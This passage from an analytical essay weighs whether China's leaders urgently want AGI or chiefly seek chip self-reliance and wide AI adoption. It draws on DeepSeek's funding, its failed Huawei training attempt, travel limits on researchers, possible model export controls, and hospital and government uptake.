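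By this estimate, four Huawei chips do the work of one GB300. Huawei tries to compensate for its weaker chips by linking many of them together. Its new Atlas 950 SuperPoD links up to 8,192 of the 950 chips into one system, according to Graylin and colleagues. DeepSeek would need about 25 SuperPoDs to train a model of the size Liang described.

Liang was asking for money, so he had a reason to emphasise the shortage. His account of the equipment DeepSeek already had is more useful for judging the state's intentions. He said the company had built all its own computing clusters and would have to build large ones in future too. He also complained that many Chinese companies were training foundation models with scattered resources, which caused some waste. He thought two large companies and two small ones might eventually be enough.

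Under the AGI argument, the state would gather China's chips into very large clusters and let the best labs use them first. In May 2026, 16 months after Liang met the premier, DeepSeek was still buying its own chips, and Liang was describing the problem that such a policy would solve. He expected companies to drop out once they found that training models was less profitable than they had hoped. He did not suggest that the state would merge them or pool their chips.

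This is strong evidence against the view that the leaders want AGI urgently, and some evidence against the view that they want it but are willing to wait. The state could have started a secret programme at another institution, but that would have left out the team with the best public record.

Other labs get some small-scale help with computing. Graylin and colleagues report that local governments offer AI companies office space, faster logistics, limited computing and telecoms resources, and access to city and provincial leaders. Companies often describe access to leaders as the most valuable part. The state judges these leaders on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability, so they would have reason to want AI companies in their regions even if they knew nothing about AGI.

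DeepSeek's second funding round has eased the shortage, since the two rounds together raised about three times the amount Liang considered too little. According to Zhidx, DeepSeek doubled the second round's target partly because Nvidia's advanced chips were getting more expensive and partly to protect itself in case an AI bubble burst. If so, some of the money from China's state companies may end up paying for American chips. The government's willingness to allow that suggests it does not put self-reliance above everything else.

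### Pressure to train on Huawei chips

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend processors instead of Nvidia's after it released R1. DeepSeek tried to train its next model on them and ran into persistent technical problems. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for inference, the easier job of running a finished model. The newspaper's sources said these problems were the main reason DeepSeek missed a planned release in May.

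Officials reportedly pushed DeepSeek towards Chinese chips at the risk of slowing its research. This would be expected if the state was seeking self-reliance, but not if it was in a hurry to reach AGI. The episode is therefore better evidence than the funding for deciding between the two arguments.

The account depends on unnamed sources, who described encouragement, not an order. DeepSeek was able to return to Nvidia when the attempt failed, so the officials involved did not require Chinese chips in all circumstances. They may have underestimated how long the change would take. The episode also does not rule out a long-term interest in AGI.

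Huawei's chips were still a poor substitute a year later. People in the industry told Graylin and colleagues that the chips were about two generations behind the best international ones, and one called them "less than H100", an Nvidia chip from 2022. Chinese labs still trained their most advanced models largely on Nvidia's much newer Blackwell hardware, which they accessed through partners abroad. Adapting models to Chinese chips also took up engineers' time.

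Liang was more hopeful about Chinese chips than this suggests. He told the investors that Chinese chips had a historic opportunity. Customers used to struggle to use them because most AI software relied on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Now that AI can write code, he said, building an alternative is much easier. He wanted DeepSeek's models to be affordable and run on Chinese chips, and he hoped to buy chips at a reasonable price so that he would not have to design his own.

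Liang had his own reasons to want good Chinese chips, though the government wants much the same thing. With them, DeepSeek would no longer depend on American export policy or on data centres in other countries. Its later work on Chinese hardware is therefore weaker evidence of official pressure than its failed attempt in 2025, when it reportedly tried to use chips that were not ready.

### Limits on travel

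The state reportedly became more protective of AI researchers soon after Xi's meeting. At the end of February 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that the travelers might reveal confidential information, or that the Americans might detain them and use them in negotiations. In March, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely and that High-Flyer was holding their passports. It also reported that officials in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, were screening investors who wanted to meet the company.

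These reports also rely on unnamed sources, and it is unclear who made which decisions. An employer that holds its staff's passports may be following an official request or protecting its own secrets. By the second funding round, DeepSeek was vetting investors itself, according to STAR Market Daily.

The same advice appeared in public in July 2026. China.com reported on 23 July that Hu Xijin, a well-known commentator and former editor of the nationalist Party newspaper Global Times, had warned Yang Zhilin and Liang not to go to the United States. Hu has no official power to restrict anyone's travel, so his warning is better evidence of a nationalist mood than of a new policy.

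Limits like these would follow from either argument, so the reports are not evidence for one over the other. The fear of detention does not depend on AGI. In 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, at the request of the United States, and she could not return to China for nearly three years.

The travel limits show that attention from the leadership also brings restrictions. Singer and Sheehan's history of AI policy implied that founders who gained access to policymakers could expect closer supervision. For DeepSeek, this seems to have begun within weeks of Liang sitting in the front row at the meeting with Xi.

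### Possible limits on exporting models

Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that Beijing was considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models and chip technology. According to Graylin and colleagues' summary, officials had already met large technology companies to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most capable models, including unreleased ones.

That month, however, the labs' leaders told the visitors in Shanghai that they were under no government pressure to stop publishing their models' weights. Alibaba had become less open with some of its models, but the leaders called this a business decision.

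Graylin and colleagues offer three explanations: officials may not have told the labs yet, they may disagree among themselves, or the planned restriction may be narrower than a general end to open weights. The lab leaders also had a reason to play down any pressure in front of foreign visitors, because many of their customers are abroad. Disagreement among officials seems the most natural explanation, because Xi repeated China's commitment to open-source AI at the same conference.

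Officials could keep an open-weight model from foreigners only by stopping the lab from publishing the weights. Chinese hospitals and local governments would then lose free models that they can run on their own machines, unless the labs supplied them privately. Export limits would therefore conflict with the government's aim of spreading AI at home.

If Beijing imposed such limits, they would be weak evidence for both the AGI argument and the self-reliance motive, about equally. Limits that covered only the few most capable models and clearly hurt Chinese users and companies would be better evidence that officials saw those models as more than valuable products.

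The labs' releases are easier to interpret. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, its largest model, as Xi was opening the conference. Liang promised investors that he would keep DeepSeek's models open while pursuing AGI, according to Fan and Li. China.com's account of his talk adds that DeepSeek publishes the same models it uses internally, without holding back better versions. The state has let American labs study this work for the almost two years since R1. This counts against the idea that China's leaders see themselves in a close race to AGI, and it is what a government would allow if it mainly wanted people to use Chinese AI.

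The leaders may think that openness helps a country that is behind, since Chinese labs can build on each other's published methods. A government that wanted AGI could tolerate open weights until its labs took the lead. If China is in such a race, its policy should change as its models catch up, so the July 2026 reports matter even though officials were only considering limits.

The state also appears to want the companies themselves to stay close to home. Graylin and colleagues describe Beijing as reluctant to see its leading technology companies list abroad, and Hong Kong as their link to foreign capital. MiniMax listed there in January 2026, and DeepSeek is preparing to list in Shanghai. This fits the prestige motive, since officials seeking prestige would try to keep a winning company Chinese, but it would fit an ambition to build AGI equally well.

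### Government offices and hospitals

Public bodies began using DeepSeek's models almost as soon as R1 became famous. In February 2025 Futian, a district of Shenzhen, introduced 70 "digital employees" built on DeepSeek for office work such as checking documents and sorting residents' requests. That spring, Tien Yin Wong of Tsinghua University and three co-authors wrote in JAMA, the American medical journal, that about 300 Chinese hospitals had adopted the company's models since January. They worried that this was too fast, because the models can produce plausible but wrong medical answers.

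Such figures overstate how much the models changed daily work. A hospital counts as an adopter even if it has only added a DeepSeek chatbot to its website. Local officials also had a reason to announce adoption quickly, since Liang had just been seen with Xi and using DeepSeek was an easy way to look up to date.

This adoption is expected under the diffusion motive, but it is also compatible with the AGI argument. It cost the central government little because DeepSeek's weights were free and each hospital or district paid for its own machines.

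The hardware in use is a better test of whether the government is in a hurry to reach AGI. Thousands of small installations use processors that such a government might have wanted for research, although many of those chips would have been too weak to train a frontier model. It would have had some reason to slow the rush to set up these installations. Instead, the State Council encouraged wider adoption in August 2025 by setting AI Plus targets for how widely people should use AI.
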